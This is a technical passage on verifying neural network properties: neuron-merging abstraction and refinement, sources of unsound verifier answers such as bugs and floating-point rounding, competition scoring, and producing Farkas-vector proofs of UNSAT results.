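y = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

Both neurons have positive outgoing weights and raise the output, so the tool can merge them. Their weights from x₁ are both 1, and the larger of their weights from x₂, −1 and −2, is −1. The outgoing weights add up to 3, so the merged network is

ȳ = 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The merged neuron's value is at least as large as either original value, because x₁ and x₂ are never negative and none of their weights went down, so ȳ ≥ y. In deeper layers, the incoming values are ReLU outputs, which are also non-negative. If the network's inputs can be negative, one can shift them to start at zero and adjust the biases.

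The highest possible x₁ − x₂ is ½, so ȳ is at most 3/2. The true maximum of y is 1, because x₁ − 2x₂ is never positive and the second neuron adds nothing. What the loop does depends on the query:

- For y ≥ 2, the merged network gives UNSAT, and so the original query is UNSAT too.
- For y ≥ 1.2, the verifier may return x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ½, where ȳ = 1.5. The original output there is 1, so the counterexample is spurious. The tool splits the merged neuron, which in this small case restores the original network, and the verifier returns UNSAT.
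- For y ≥ 0.8, the same input is a genuine counterexample. But the verifier might instead return x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = ½, where ȳ = 0.9 and y is only 0.6. The loop would then refine the network although a counterexample was close by.

### Choosing what to merge and what to split

If the tool merges as many neurons as it can, every hidden layer ends up with at most four neurons. Elboher and colleagues compared this with a method that tests a sample of allowed inputs after each merge and stops when the abstract network violates the property on one of them. Each merge in this second method combines the pair of neurons whose incoming weights are most alike, judged by the largest difference between corresponding weights.

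They expected the cautious method to do better because it should need fewer refinements, but merging everything was almost always faster on the ACAS Xu networks. They suggest that the verifier can solve queries on very small networks so quickly that extra rounds matter little.

For refinement, the tool looks for the original neuron that seems most responsible for the spurious counterexample. It runs both networks on the counterexample and computes, for each incoming connection of each original neuron,

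|w − w̄| · |v − v̄|,

where w and v are the connection's weight and the neuron's value in the original network, and w̄ and v̄ are the corresponding figures for the merged neuron. It then separates the neuron with the largest product from its group. In the example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = ½, the first neuron scores 0 because merging left its weights unchanged. The second scores |−2 + 1| · |0 − ½| = ½, so the tool separates the second neuron. One such step may not be enough to rule out the counterexample.

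### What merging gained over plain Marabou

Elboher and colleagues used Marabou as the verifier inside the loop and compared this combination with Marabou alone, allowing 20 hours per query. The 90 safety queries test two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and the 900 robustness queries test 20 inputs on each network. Median times cover only the queries that both tools solved.

| Queries | Tool | Solved | Median solving time | Average size of the network that settled the query |
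|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety | Marabou | 35 | 63,671 s | 310 neurons |
| 90 safety | CEGAR-NN | 58 | 1,045 s | 385 neurons |
| 900 robustness | Marabou | 893 | 15.07 s | 310 neurons |
| 900 robustness | CEGAR-NN | 805 | 0.026 s | 104.4 neurons |

On the safety queries, the loop solved 23 more and was about 60 times as fast at the median. The networks used to settle these queries were larger on average than the originals, because the sorting step first splits the 300 hidden neurons into as many as 1,200. The team thinks the queries were still easier because many of the original neurons remained merged.

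The robustness results are more mixed, since the loop was nearly 600 times as fast at the median but solved 88 fewer queries. The times include only the verifier's work on the queries. When that takes 0.026 seconds, building the abstract network may well take longer, so the real speedup is probably smaller. The lost queries are more worrying because Marabou could solve nearly all of them without abstraction.

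### When refinement costs more than it saves

If each abstract network gives another spurious counterexample, refinement can continue until it reaches the original network. The verifier then has to solve the full query, and the earlier rounds were wasted. With CEGAR-NN, the last network can be harder to verify than the one the user supplied, because it may still contain the extra copies from the sorting step.

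The time lost to failed rounds depends on how fast the solving time grows. If each refinement doubles it, the rounds take 1, 2, 4, 8, ... units of time, and all the failed rounds together take about as long as the last one. The loop then takes at most twice as long as solving the original query directly. But if the solving time hardly grows and the loop needs a hundred rounds, it takes about a hundred times as long. A long series of small refinements is therefore a bad idea for queries that were already fairly easy.

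On a SAT query, step 3 of the loop can never end the run, because any counterexample to the original network is also a counterexample to every abstract network. The loop has to keep refining until the verifier happens to return a genuine counterexample. A quick gradient attack on the original network before the loop starts would avoid some of this work.

Researchers have tried to reduce the loss by reusing work from earlier rounds, losing less precision in each merge, and restoring many neurons at a time.

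### Reusing work between rounds

CEGAR-NN starts each round from scratch, even though the new network differs from the last by only a neuron or so. In *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022) present AR⁴, a tool that carries clauses about phases over from one round to the next.

In their example, the query is whether a network's output can exceed 14. The verifier works on an abstract network and refutes the case in which a merged neuron is active. With that neuron inactive, it finds a counterexample where the abstract output is 16 but the original output is 9. The counterexample is spurious, so the tool splits the merged neuron into neurons 1 and 2. The earlier refutation gives a clause for the new network, "neuron 1 is inactive, or neuron 2 is inactive". If the verifier later makes neuron 1 active, unit propagation makes neuron 2 inactive.

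The clause is valid for two reasons. First, the refined network's output is never higher than the abstract network's, so a counterexample to the refined network is also a counterexample to the abstract one. Second, if neurons 1 and 2 were both active at such a counterexample, the merged neuron would be active too, and the verifier has already refuted that case. For neurons that lower the output, the clause requires at least one of the two to be active.

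This reasoning seems to support a stronger clause than the published one. The merged neuron's input is at least as large as each original neuron's, so if the merged neuron can't be active, neither neuron 1 nor neuron 2 can be.

Clauses also have to account for other splits the verifier made before it refuted the case. AR⁴ uses a clause only when three conditions hold:

- The verifier has made the same splits in the earlier layers, and on the other neurons of the same layer, as it had in the abstract network.
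- Its splits on the two restored neurons match its split on the merged neuron.
- In all later layers, it has already made every neuron that raises the output active and every neuron that lowers the output inactive.

The last condition is strict because it allows only one pattern of phases in the later layers. Clauses also become weaker as refinement continues. If the tool splits a neuron that appears in a clause, two literals replace one, and the longer clause excludes fewer cases.

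The experiments compared AR⁴ with CEGAR-NN, not with plain Marabou, on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of two hours each. AR⁴ timed out on 102 queries and CEGAR-NN on 125. AR⁴ was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. It visited an average of 5.6 search-tree states per query, compared with 7.2 for CEGAR-NN.

Those trees are very small, so there were few cases to skip. Keeping track of the clauses took 82 seconds of an average 885-second run. The method also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas CEGAR-NN can use any complete verifier as it is.

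### Freezing neurons instead of merging them

Merging uses only weights. In the small example, this raised the maximum from 1 to 3/2, although bounds on the second neuron would have shown it is always inactive. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) adds an operation that uses bounds. Its tool, NARv, can "freeze" a neuron by replacing it with a constant, which is the neuron's upper bound if the neuron raises the output and its lower bound if the neuron lowers it. NARv then adds the constant's contribution to the next layer's biases and deletes the neuron.

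Freezing the second neuron in the example replaces it with 0, which leaves 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its maximum is 1, so a network with one hidden neuron is enough to answer the query y ≥ 1.2 without refinement. Freezing works well when a neuron's range is narrow, while merging suits neurons with similar weights. In another small network from Liu and colleagues, the output for one input is 5. Merging raises it to 15, but freezing raises it only to 7.

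NARv also sorts neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output. This is enough for sound merging, and it at most doubles the number of hidden neurons instead of quadrupling it.

To choose the next step, NARv estimates each neuron's value as the midpoint of its bounds and takes the neuron with the smallest estimate. It then estimates the loss from freezing this neuron and from merging it with each possible partner, and applies the step with the smallest estimated loss. These loss estimates are rough. In the example, the estimated loss is zero for both freezing and merging, although merging increases the maximum by half.

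The result of merging neurons in two neighbouring layers depends on the order, so a tool that undoes these steps in an arbitrary order could end up with a network that no longer guarantees an output at least as high as the original's. Suppose neurons A1 and A2 in one layer feed B1 and B2 in the next, with weight 1 from A1 to B1 and from A2 to B2, and weight 0 on the other connections. If the tool merges B1 and B2 first, the weights from A1 and A2 both become max(1, 0) = 1, and merging A1 and A2 then adds them to get 2. If it merges A1 and A2 first, the weights to B1 and B2 are both 1 + 0 = 1, and merging B1 and B2 leaves the weight at 1.

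Liu and colleagues therefore record the dependencies between steps in a graph. NARv may undo a step only if no remaining step depends on it. This is less restrictive than undoing steps in reverse order, so the tool can often choose among several. It chooses the one that should restore the most accuracy at the spurious counterexample, and repeats this until the refined network no longer violates the property there. It then runs the verifier again, so it doesn't need a separate run for each restored neuron.

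NARv is sound and complete as long as the verifier inside it is. Liu and colleagues tested it with Marabou and Planet on ACAS Xu, a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a CIFAR-10 classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons. NARv reduced verification time by up to 86.3% compared with Marabou alone and up to 78.0% compared with Planet alone. It was 11.6 to 26.6 times as fast as CEGAR-NN.

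### Merging neurons with similar bounds

CORA, the verifier from the Technical University of Munich, can reduce a network without sorting its neurons. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) group neurons whose outputs stay close to the same value for every allowed input. Each group, or "merge bucket", contains neurons whose bounds lie within [y − δ, y + δ], where y is a central value and δ is a tolerance. CORA deletes these neurons and adds their possible contributions to the next layer's biases, which become intervals instead of single numbers.

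Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example with three neurons whose outputs lie in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11]. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5. After the merge, the next neuron's bias, which was 0, becomes

1·[0, 0] + 1·[0, 0] − 5·[0.09, 0.11] = [−0.55, −0.45].

The interval contains every contribution the three neurons can make, so the reduced network's possible outputs include the original's. A verifier can treat the interval as an extra input that ranges from −0.55 to −0.45, so most other tools can use the reduced network.

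The interval discards any relationship between the merged neurons' values and the rest of the network, which is also why interval propagation is imprecise. CORA limits this loss of precision by merging only neurons with narrow ranges. Since the interval covers errors in both directions, the method works for any set of forbidden outputs and for sigmoid and other activation functions as well as ReLU.

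CORA can place buckets at fixed values (such as 0 for ReLU, or 0 and 1 for sigmoid) or at the midpoints of the neurons' ranges. Midpoints are useful for image networks because neighbouring pixels often have similar values. For one CIFAR-10 image, 21 buckets covered all 3,072 input values when each could change by up to 0.01.

The refinement loop is simpler than CEGAR and doesn't use counterexamples. CORA starts by keeping a very small share of neurons and searches for the δ that gives this share. It builds the reduced network layer by layer during verification, using quick interval bounds to decide which neurons to merge before it computes more precise sets. If CORA can't prove the property, it increases the share and tries again, until it reaches 100% and works on the original network. This loop still repeats work, but it can restore many neurons in one round.

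A reduced network is valid only for the input set that CORA used to compute the bounds and for subsets of that set. A verifier that splits this set can therefore reuse the reduced network on every piece.

Ladner and Althoff tested three digit classifiers with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons. With a fixed tolerance of 0.01, CORA kept an average of 5% to 15% of the neurons and still verified all 100 images. They report a similar reduction in verification time. Their baseline is CORA on the full network, not a faster verifier.

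A different experiment shows the drawback of a larger tolerance. It used networks with six layers of 200 neurons and allowed each pixel to change by 0.005.

| Tolerance δ | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: images verified | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: images verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 42% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |

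For the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removes more neurons but leaves more images unverified. For the ReLU network, raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.1 removes almost no additional neurons and leaves 24 more images unverified. Most of the neurons CORA removes from the ReLU network are probably inactive for every allowed input, so removing them introduces no error.

*DeepAbstract* (2020) merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset. It keeps one neuron from each group and adds the outgoing weights of the others to its own. But two neurons can agree on every image in the dataset and differ on another allowed input, so the merge needs a separate error bound before it can support an UNSAT answer. According to Ladner and Althoff, 80% to 90% of the neurons remain once the method has to provide such bounds.

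### Refining the relaxation instead

Merging neurons has had little visible influence on the leading tools. In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 competition, none of the top six teams mentions replacing the network with a smaller one. Even CORA's team describes only zonotopes, splitting and narrowing the input set. These tools keep all the neurons and vary the precision of the relaxation.

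nnenum does this with several levels of abstraction. Its most precise sets are star sets. A star set consists of a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, with linear constraints on the weights. A zonotope has the same form but lets each weight range freely between −1 and 1, so its bounds require only addition. nnenum also has preliminary support for linear bounds like those of CROWN and DeepPoly. The coarser levels can close easy cases quickly, and exact analysis with star sets keeps the tool complete.

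A failed attempt at a coarse level wastes some time, as a spurious counterexample does in CEGAR. The loss is easier to limit because there are only a few levels, whereas merging can take as many rounds as there are neurons to restore. nnenum came sixth out of seven in 2025, but this is weak evidence about the value of its levels because it ran without a GPU and entered only 12 of the 25 benchmarks.

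Another approach refines the relaxation only where it still allows a violation. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) starts with DeepPoly's bounds. If they fail to prove the property, the method uses linear programming to tighten them within the spurious region, the part of the relaxation with forbidden outputs. It can repeat this step with the tighter bounds. The method verified more robustness properties than DeepPoly alone.

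The running example shows why this helps. The triangle relaxation allows the forbidden outputs, z ≥ ¼, only if x lies between −½ and ½. On this smaller range the triangles are half as tall, and z can reach ¼ only at x = 0. With x fixed at 0, the relaxation gives z = 0, so two rounds of narrowing show that the query is UNSAT without a case split.

The narrowing uses the whole set of violations that the relaxation allows. A single spurious counterexample can't narrow the range like this, because ruling out one input leaves all its neighbours. Clip-and-Verify and CORA's current method both apply this narrowing idea on a GPU.

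## How verifiers come to give wrong answers

The methods described so far are sound in theory, but the programs that implement them can return UNSAT for a query that has a counterexample. Such an error is hard to notice because an UNSAT answer does not include an input that can be run through the network. To expose the error, someone has to find the counterexample that the verifier missed. Gradient attacks may not find it, since the queries that need a long search are mostly those on which attacks have already failed.

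### Programming errors

*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* says that verification tools have more than 20,000 lines of code and that bugs are inevitable. A bug that makes the bounds too tight is harder to spot than one that makes them too loose, because the tool proves more properties in less time and seems to have improved. When the bounds are too loose, the tool proves less than it should, and its developers will probably investigate.

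In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported UNSAT for every query in a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image classifiers built around a mechanism called attention. The α,β-CROWN team had already removed the queries on which an attack found a counterexample, and no entrant found one for the remaining queries. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou's results were later found to be unsound.

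Marabou's wrong answers seem to have come from how it used another program, Gurobi. According to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024), Marabou computed DeepPoly-style bounds and then passed the problem to Gurobi, which could report that the problem had no solution even when counterexamples were expected. The α,β-CROWN team discovered the fault, and the Marabou team was still working on it when the report came out.

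Developers can catch some bugs by testing a verifier's bounds. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales that entered the 2026 competition, runs sample inputs through the network and checks whether the resulting values fall within the bounds it computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug. The test can miss errors that affect only a few inputs, because the samples may not include those inputs.

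### Rounding inside the verifier

Soundness proofs usually assume exact real numbers, but verifiers mostly compute with floating-point numbers. These keep only about 16 significant decimal digits in the 64-bit format and about 7 in the 32-bit format, so the computer rounds the result of almost every operation.

This can produce a wrong answer in a modified version of the running example. The output was z = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 1, which is always 0. Suppose the constant 1 is replaced by the sum of ten copies of 0.1, and the query is whether z ≥ 0 is possible. The correct answer is SAT, because every input is a counterexample. But 0.1 has no exact binary representation, and adding the copies one after another in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 0.9999999999999999. A verifier that uses this total can conclude that z is at most about −10⁻¹⁶ and return UNSAT.

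Most queries leave a much larger margin than this. However, rounding errors can build up over millions of operations, and each one is far larger in 32-bit arithmetic than in 64-bit. α,β-CROWN can run in either format. Linear programming solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints slightly, often by up to about 10⁻⁶.

Two papers from 2021 showed that numerical error can make verifiers give wrong answers in practice. Jia and Rinard, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs to an already trained network that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also built networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. Zombori and colleagues, in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that someone could design a network that a complete verifier wrongly accepts as robust. They could block their own attack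 by slightly perturbing the network's weights, but they expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

Rounding is therefore a bigger concern when the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the user. Accidental errors should mostly affect queries where the worst output lies very close to the forbidden region, but a malicious designer can build a network in which small errors change the verifier's answer.

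### The network that actually runs

Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would prove a property of the network as a function on real numbers, not of the deployed network, which rounds its results.

The rounded results depend on the order of operations. If a computer adds the ten terms of 0.1 in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets exactly 1, so at x = 0 it outputs z = 0, which is forbidden. A computer that adds the terms one by one and then subtracts h₃ outputs about −10⁻¹⁶, which is allowed. GPUs usually split long sums among many parallel units, so the order can change with the hardware or the software library.

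Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples at VNN-COMP 2025 violated the property on the machine where they were found but not on other hardware. The organisers had not noticed this in earlier competitions.

Rounding can also break assumptions about individual functions. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level (2025)* gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of the sigmoid. SoftSign never decreases on the real numbers as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it sometimes does, because a tiny increase in x can raise the rounded denominator by a larger step. A verifier that bounds SoftSign by evaluating it at the two ends of an interval relies on it never decreasing, so the bounds can be wrong for the deployed function.

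The file that a verifier reads often contains too little information to settle such questions. According to the same paper, common exchange formats hide most of the implementation, including number formats and numerical optimisations. One alternative is to verify the code that computes the network, using general software verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic. But these tools scale badly to large networks, so their users have had to go back to real-number models or settle for testing.

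### Planting counterexamples

Testing a verifier for false UNSAT answers requires queries that are known to be SAT but whose counterexamples are hard to find. SoundnessBench supplies them by training networks to contain hidden counterexamples:

1. For half of the examples in a dataset, pick a random input within the permitted distance and a random wrong class.
2. Train the network to choose the wrong class at the planted input, but only by a small margin. Zhou and colleagues found that larger margins made the counterexamples easier for attacks to find.
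3. At the same time, attack the network repeatedly and train it to resist. The training reuses attacks from several recent rounds, because resisting only the newest ones tends to undo earlier progress.
4. Run a stronger attack on the finished network. Discard every query where this attack succeeds or where the planted input did not become a counterexample.

The other half of the examples have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every answer should be SAT. The benchmark has 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

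The 2025 competition included 50 queries built on the same idea, all of them SAT. Three tools have results on these queries.

| Tool | SAT (correct) | UNSAT (wrong) | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 32 |

NeuralSAT was wrong on 24% of the queries and CORA on 36%. α,β-CROWN had a perfect score, which is less impressive because its own team proposed the benchmark.

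Another benchmark from that year, SAT ReLU, also has known answers. It encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, much as the NP-hardness proof does. NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 correctly, so passing one soundness test does not guarantee passing another. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* constructs queries whose correct answers follow from mathematical analysis. Running popular verifiers on these queries revealed an implementation bug and several concerns about numerical tolerances.

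### How the competition settles disagreements

Most competition queries have no known answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. If two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. If the counterexample is valid, the UNSAT answer is wrong. If no tool produces a valid counterexample, the UNSAT answer earns 10 points even though nobody has proved it.

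One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, which discourages guessing. But a tool that guessed UNSAT would still gain points on average if other tools refuted fewer than one in 16 of its guesses. On a benchmark like the 2023 vision transformers, where nobody found a counterexample, every UNSAT guess would have counted as correct.

Because of the hardware problem, the 2025 organisers counted wrong results in two ways. When they reran a counterexample, one check required it to violate the property exactly, and the other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The table covers the regular track and includes SAT answers that lacked a valid counterexample.

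| Tool | Wrong results, exact check | Wrong results, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The exact check missed many errors. NeuralSAT and CORA got full points for their 30 UNSAT answers on the SoundnessBench queries, although all of these queries are SAT by construction. α,β-CROWN got full points for answering SAT. Contradictory answers also got credit on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark with 1,080 queries. α,β-CROWN got credit for 433 UNSAT answers and 647 SAT answers, while SobolBox got credit for 795 UNSAT answers, at least 362 of which must contradict α,β-CROWN's.

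The error count with tolerance may include answers that were right. PyRAT's two errors appear only when the check allows a tolerance, so the counterexamples to its answers may not violate the original property.

NNV's rank on the cifar100 benchmark depended heavily on the check. NNV answered UNSAT on 190 of the 200 queries and came first under the exact check. With the tolerance, 19 of these answers counted as wrong and NNV came last, with −1,140 points. Its entry included a method that offers only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the errors. The other 171 answers still counted as correct, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 properties on the same benchmark.

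The organisers changed the rules again for 2026. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance loosens a query's constraints, which can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one. A counterexample's input must now meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute its output with fixed software versions. If that output also violates the property exactly, tools that answered UNSAT lose points. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the SAT answer still earns full points, but tools that answered UNSAT aren't penalised.

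Two opposite answers can therefore both earn points when the output is close to the boundary. This seems a reasonable compromise, because the correct answer to such queries may differ from one machine to another. The organisers acknowledge that their reference software is only one floating-point implementation.

### What would help

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding outwards, which means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the example with ten terms of 0.1, the upper bound on their sum would then be slightly above 1, and the verifier would no longer rule out z ≥ 0. PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness. This makes the bounds slightly wider, and the verifier has to control the rounding or add an allowance for it. Outward rounding also does not protect against programming errors.

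Covering the deployed network takes a larger allowance. In 32-bit arithmetic, a standard result limits the rounding error of a sum of n products wᵢvᵢ to roughly

n · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ|wᵢvᵢ|,

whatever the order of addition. For a neuron with 784 inputs of at most 1 and weights of 0.05, this comes to about 0.002. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case, and later layers can amplify the error. A verifier that includes the allowance may fail to prove properties that do hold on the deployed machine. It also needs to know which number format that machine uses.

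Proofs let a separate checker repeat the verifier's arithmetic exactly, so it can catch a bad step whether it came from a programming error or from rounding. PICID's proofs have already caught some errors. But a proof about the real-number network doesn't cover rounding in the deployed one, so the user still needs to allow for it. Kaulen and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

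## Producing a proof from the search

A proof of an UNSAT answer has to cover every allowed input. A search like Marabou's already produces most of what such a proof needs, because it ends with a tree of cases and a numerical refutation at every leaf. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, showed how a verifier can record these refutations during the search. As far as they knew, no earlier neural network verifier could prove its UNSAT answers. Their method suits verifiers that combine simplex with case splits, and works for ReLU and other activation functions made of linear pieces.

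### Refuting a leaf

At a leaf, the linear constraints A·**x** = 0 and l ≤ **x** ≤ u have no solution. To prove this, Isac and colleagues use a variant of Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints. Let w be a vector with one multiplier for each equation, and let c₁, c₂, ... be the coefficients of the combined equation, so that wᵀA**x** = Σ cᵢxᵢ. The constraints have no solution exactly when some w satisfies

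Σ cᵢuᵢ (over all cᵢ > 0) + Σ cᵢlᵢ (over all cᵢ < 0) < 0.

The left side is the largest value that wᵀA**x** can take within the bounds. If that value is below 0, w proves that no solution exists, because a solution would satisfy every equation and so make any weighted sum of them equal 0. The lemma also guarantees that every impossible leaf has such a vector.

The running example has two leaves, one with neuron 1 active and one with it inactive. The table gives a Farkas vector for each.

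| | Equation | Multiplier, neuron 1 active | Multiplier, neuron 1 inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | x − b₁ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E2 | −x − b₂ = 0 | 0 | −1 |
| E3 | x + c − b₃ = 0 | −1 | −1 |
| E4 | h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + c − z = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E5 | h₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| E6 | h₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E7 | h₃ − b₃ − a₃ = 0 | 1 | 1 |

With neuron 1 active, the sum is

(x − b₁) − (x + c − b₃) + (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + c − z) − (h₁ − b₁ − a₁) + (h₃ − b₃ − a₃) = 0,

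and almost everything cancels, leaving

a₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z = 0.

The learned clause "neuron 1 is inactive" comes from this equation. The split gives a₁ ≤ 0, so its left side is at most −¼ and the leaf is impossible.

With neuron 1 inactive, the sum is

(x + b₂) − (x + c − b₃) + (h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + c − z) + (h₂ − b₂ − a₂) + (h₃ − b₃ − a₃) = 0,

which reduces to

h₁ − a₂ − a₃ − z = 0.

This time the split sets h₁ ≤ 0, and the left side is again at most −¼.

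No vector can refute the query at the root using only the original bounds, because the linear constraints allow the spurious solution x = 0, h₁ = ½, z = ½.

### Keeping the multipliers ready

Simplex creates new rows only by adding multiples of existing ones, so each row is a weighted sum of the original equations. To recover the weights, the verifier can give each original equation an extra variable that appears in that equation with coefficient 1 and nowhere else. Whenever simplex combines rows, it combines the coefficients of the extra variables too, so their coefficients in any later row are the weights of the original equations in that row.

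This would be enough if simplex always found the contradiction in a single row with the original bounds. In practice, verifiers tighten bounds thousands of times, and each new bound can depend on several earlier ones. Storing a separate proof for every new bound would waste a lot of memory, because the final contradiction may need only a few of those bounds.

Isac and colleagues instead store two vectors for each variable, one that explains its current upper bound and one that explains its current lower bound. They distinguish ground bounds, which come from the query or from a split, from bounds that the verifier derives along the way. Both of a variable's vectors start at zero, since ground bounds need no explanation. Suppose the verifier then uses the row xᵢ = Σ cⱼxⱼ to derive a new upper bound:

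u′(xᵢ) = Σ cⱼu′(xⱼ) (over cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼl′(xⱼ) (over cⱼ < 0),

where u′ and l′ are the current bounds. It updates the vector for this bound in the same way:

f_u(xᵢ) = Σ cⱼf_u(xⱼ) (over cⱼ > 0) + Σ cⱼf_l(xⱼ) (over cⱼ < 0) + coef.

Here f_u and f_l are the vectors for upper and lower bounds, and coef holds the multipliers that produce the row Σ cⱼxⱼ − xᵢ = 0 from the original equations. The rule for lower bounds is the same with upper and lower swapped.

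The steps below show how the vectors build up over the bound-tightening rounds in the running example. They take place at the root, before any split, and each vector appears as a sum of equations.

1. E4 gives h₃ = h₁ − h₂ + c − z ≤ 1 − 0 + 1 − ¼ = 7/4. The bounds on the right are all ground bounds, so the vector for this upper bound is E4.
2. E7 gives b₃ = h₃ − a₃ ≤ 7/4. This step uses the new bound on h₃, so the vector is E4 + E7.
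3. E3 gives x = b₃ − c ≤ ¾. The vector is E4 + E7 − E3, with a minus sign because the rule needs x to have coefficient −1.

Adding the equations, weighted by the numbers in the last vector, gives h₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z − x = 0, or x = h₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z. The ground bounds then give x ≤ 1 − 0 − 0 − ¼ = ¾ in one step. Since h₃ and b₃ don't appear in this equation, the verifier no longer needs their bounds to justify the bound on x. In this example, it stores only 24 vectors of seven numbers each, two for each of the twelve variables, however many times it tightens the bounds.

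Each vector proves its bound by contradiction. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) explains that proving a tighter bound is equivalent to proving that its negation is UNSAT. If x were greater than ¾, the left side of h₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z − x = 0 would be less than 1 − 0 − 0 − ¼ − ¾ = 0, so the equation could not hold.

The verifier can refute a leaf as soon as some variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. It subtracts the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's, w = f_u(xᵢ) − f_l(xᵢ), to get a Farkas vector for the leaf, so it doesn't have to solve another linear program to find the multipliers. With neuron 1 active, for example, simplex can reach the row z = a₁ − h₂ − a₃, which gives z ≤ 0. The vector for this bound is the "active" column of the table. The opposing bound, z ≥ ¼, comes from the query and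 has a zero vector, so the subtraction leaves the column unchanged.

### Recording the splits

The verifier builds the proof tree alongside the search tree. Each split adds two children to the current node, one for each phase, and each refuted case becomes a leaf with its Farkas vector. Sometimes a split contradicts an existing bound directly, for instance by making a neuron inactive when the query requires it to output at least ¼. The leaf then needs only the name of the variable whose bounds conflict.

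In a child node, the bounds that the split introduces become ground bounds, and the verifier resets their vectors to zero. All other vectors carry over from the parent and stay valid, because a split only tightens the ground bounds, so each vector proves a bound at least as strong as before. At the root of the example, the vector for x proves x ≤ ¾. In the child where neuron 1 is inactive, h₁ ≤ 0, and the same vector proves x ≤ 0 − 0 − 0 − ¼ = −¼.

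In the 2022 version, making a neuron active added the equation h = b, so the vectors became longer further down the tree. Later versions avoid this by using an encoding with auxiliary variables.

For the running example, the finished proof is a root with two leaves and a vector of seven multipliers at each leaf. A program checks it by confirming that the leaves cover both phases of neuron 1 and that each vector gives a negative maximum. This takes only addition, multiplication and comparison.

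### Why ReLU lemmas need their own rules

Verifiers also derive bounds from the ReLU function, and Farkas vectors alone can't justify all of these bounds. Suppose the verifier continues at the root of the example instead of splitting. It has proved x ≤ ¾, so b₁ ≤ ¾ by E1, and since h₁ = ReLU(b₁), it derives h₁ ≤ ¾. No combination of the equations can prove this last step, because the linear constraints allow x = 0, h₁ = 1 and z = 1, which violates the new bound.

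Isac and colleagues therefore store such a step as a lemma with four parts: the bound that caused it, a Farkas vector that proves the causing bound, the rule that the verifier applied, and the new bound. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules. For h = ReLU(b), the 2022 list has five:

- If b has a positive lower bound, h has the same lower bound.
- Any upper bound on h is also an upper bound on b.
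- If h has a positive lower bound, b has the same lower bound.
- If b has a positive upper bound, h has the same upper bound.
- If b's upper bound is zero or negative, h's upper bound is 0.

In the later encoding, which has auxiliary variables, the first two rules don't need lemmas. They follow from h = b + a and a ≥ 0, so an ordinary Farkas vector can prove them. The last three do need lemmas because they depend on the shape of ReLU. This encoding also needs rules for the auxiliary variable, such as a ≤ 0 when b can't be negative.

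Once the verifier has stored a lemma, its new bound counts as a ground bound in that node and everything below it. This is enough to prove the running example without a split:

1. The vector E1 − E3 + E4 + E7 gives the equation h₁ − h₂ − a₃ − z − b₁ = 0, which proves b₁ ≤ ¾. A lemma turns this into h₁ ≤ ¾.
2. With the new bound on h₁, the same vector proves b₁ ≤ ½, and a second lemma gives h₁ ≤ ½.
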